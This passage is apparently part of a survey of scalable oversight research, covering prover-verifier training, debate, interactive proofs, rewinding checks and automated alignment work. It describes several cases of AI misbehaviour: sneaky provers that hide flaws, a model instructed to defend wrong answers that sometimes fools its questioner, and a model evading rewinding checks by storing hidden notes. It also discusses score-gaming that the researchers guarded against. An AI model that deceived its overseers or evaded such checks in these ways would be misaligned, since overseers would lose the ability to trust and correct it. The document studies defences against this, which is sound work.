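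By the end of training, people could judge the helpful solutions as well as they could before it began, and the prover solved many more problems. But it got only about 60% right, compared with about 80% for the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. The flaws in the sneaky solutions also became subtler, and people caught them less often, though this last finding comes from a pilot study that the researchers think may be flawed.

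The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow. A verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size made training unstable.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid the loss by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution in a form that is easier to check, keeping the same answer. These are the results on a set of school mathematics problems:

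| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained in roughly the 2024 way | 22.3% |

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. The single model had to write its checkable solution without working through the problem first, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may be another major cause of its low score. They used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

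A translated solution can help an overseer judge whether the answer is right, but it may not show how the solver reached that answer, just as a post-rationalised citation doesn't show where an answer came from. Both training methods also need problems with known answers, so they are hard to apply directly to open research questions.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Some arguments are too long for a person to read in full, however clearly a model writes them. One proposal is debate, in which an AI system breaks its argument into smaller claims and a second system disputes one of them. A person then has to judge only the disputed claim.

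This fails if the opponent knows the argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that the opponent can do no better than guess. If one step out of 1,000 is false, a random challenge has a 0.1% chance of hitting it. Otherwise the judge sees a sound step and may conclude that the whole argument is sound. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats it as the main way debate could give a different result from a full check.

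*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. The prover, Alice, still breaks her argument into claims, but the estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. Alice then has to pick one of his estimates and argue that it is too high or too low. If she has hidden a flaw that neither of them can find, Bob can still win by giving her claims low probabilities, because she can't show that any particular estimate is unreasonable.

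The researchers prove that an honest Bob can do this, on average, with computing effort comparable to Alice's. But Bob can also defeat some correct arguments. To be sure of winning, an honest Alice needs a stable argument, meaning one where small changes in the probabilities of its claims don't greatly change the probability of its conclusion. For code, this could mean supplying enough tests to show that the program is probably correct, even if no single test is convincing.

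A long proof in which every step is essential seems unlikely to be stable. If confidence in each of 300 independent steps falls from 100% to 99%, confidence in the conclusion falls to about 5%. A kernel is a better check for such a proof because it goes through every step.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers, who have since become co-authors, found and fixed the error.

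### Questioning a model

An overseer can also question a single model, without a second one to argue against it. In an interactive proof, a concept from theoretical computer science, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier by answering questions the verifier chooses. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) extends this idea to a human verifier who sometimes makes mistakes.

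One example is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement, picks one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. One failed check is enough to reject the claim. As long as the checks pass, the organizer keeps picking requirements until a false claim would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every check.

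This can take a long time. If there are 100 requirements and the schedule breaks one of them, a random check has a 1% chance of picking it. If the organizer also carries out checks correctly only 90% of the time, a false claim can survive each check with probability

1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991

The organizer would need 332 passed checks to bring the overall chance below 5%. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and would miss the conflict 1% of the time, if the organizer's mistakes on the two passes are independent.

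Questioning works better when each check is likely to expose an error. For example, a quick random test can check whether someone multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly, and a wrong result fails it at least half the time. A wrong result therefore has at most about a 3% chance of passing five separate runs, provided the person running the test makes no mistakes.

The guarantee against false claims holds however the model answers, but it rests on these assumptions:

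- The claim has a definite answer and doesn't change during the questioning.
- Each check has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim.
- The person carries out each check correctly with at least a known probability.

A true claim can still fail if the model answers badly, the person makes a mistake, or time runs out.

The researchers also ran simulations in which a second model asked the questions, without these known probabilities. The results varied a lot. The table shows how often the questioner accepted the first answer without any change to it:

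| Questions | Model answering / model questioning | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (harder, many subjects) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 73% |

On the harder questions, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. In separate tests on GPQA Diamond, the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, and Haiku accepted it 6% to 9% of the time. That rate comes from only two ways of instructing Sonnet and could be higher for a model trained to persuade.

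An overseer who controls the computer a model runs on can also save the model's state, ask a question, restore that state and ask a different question. The model can't adjust its second answer to fit the first, because it has no record of the first question. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this to check long computations that rely on many outside answers, such as human judgements or database lookups. In a small experiment with a program that recognizes handwritten digits, the verifier typically looked up about 76 of these answers, even when the full computation used 67 million.

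This guarantee doesn't require a second, honest model, as debate does. But it fails if the model can store notes somewhere the overseer doesn't reset. The computation must also be robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small share of the outside answers are wrong. Many real decisions depend on one or two crucial judgements, so they aren't robust. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) introduced the robustness condition for checking a single model, along with an alternative that requires the outside answers to follow a particular mathematical pattern.

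### Safety questions without a proof or a source

An overseer cannot check many of the outputs that matter most for safety by looking up a source or verifying a proof. For example, if a model reports that its successor is safe to release, no published source can settle whether that is true, and nobody knows how to state the claim as a theorem.

Sometimes an overseer can check only something close to the real question. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses an example from earlier work on what AI systems know. A model predicts what a security camera will show in a vault that contains a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, the footage may still show a diamond, so the model's prediction can match the footage perfectly even though the diamond is gone.

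Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research has a similar problem. Researchers can't put a powerful model in a position to cause serious harm to see what it does, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about the powerful model.

Combining the results also takes judgement. Suppose ten studies suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same questionable test, that chance could be close to 10%. Checking each study's citations and calculations wouldn't show which figure is closer to the truth.

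Bowkis and colleagues expect these errors to be harder to catch in AI-written research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Models also make mistakes that a human reviewer might not think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. In most sciences, later work exposes such errors, but here a developer might release a dangerous model before that happens.

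### Making safety work measurable

One reply is that researchers can turn part of this work into scored tasks. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing and testing ways to retrain a small open model, building on each other's results.

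The researchers took several precautions against methods that would only raise the score:

- The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once and never saw the test questions.
- Another benchmark, which the agents didn't know about, tested whether the improvement carried over.
- A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.
- A separate model read the code before each run and blocked methods that broke the rules.

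In all ten cases, the top-scoring method for each behaviour also did better than the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to the hidden one. This is good evidence that training against several different checks is safer than training against one.

The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from experienced researchers on all seven behaviours for which the researchers had proposed any. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The 28 researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Each winning method was also the best of about 150, so some of its lead may be luck.

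Choosing which research to do is harder to score. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced safety researchers to rate AI-written research proposals, then tested whether models could predict which of two proposals a researcher preferred. At first, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, which is about chance. Baig and colleagues had them discuss their disagreements in pairs, then kept only confident judgements with a clear difference in score. This left 92 pairs of proposals, on which they estimate that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time.

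The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, give or take about 10 percentage points. Most of the others did no better than guessing, partly because models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. On pairs written for different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%, so the gap between the models' judgments and the labels may close.

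Even a perfect score would show only that a model can predict what experienced researchers prefer, not that the preferred research would succeed. The benchmark also leaves out the close cases, where good judgement may matter most.

Poor judgement about proposals may matter less when agents can test their ideas quickly. In the study by Chen and colleagues, agents did no better when they started from an experienced researcher's idea. But people had chosen the behaviours and validated the benchmarks beforehand. Deciding whether a benchmark for deception really measures deception is the kind of judgement that Bowkis and colleagues consider hard to check.
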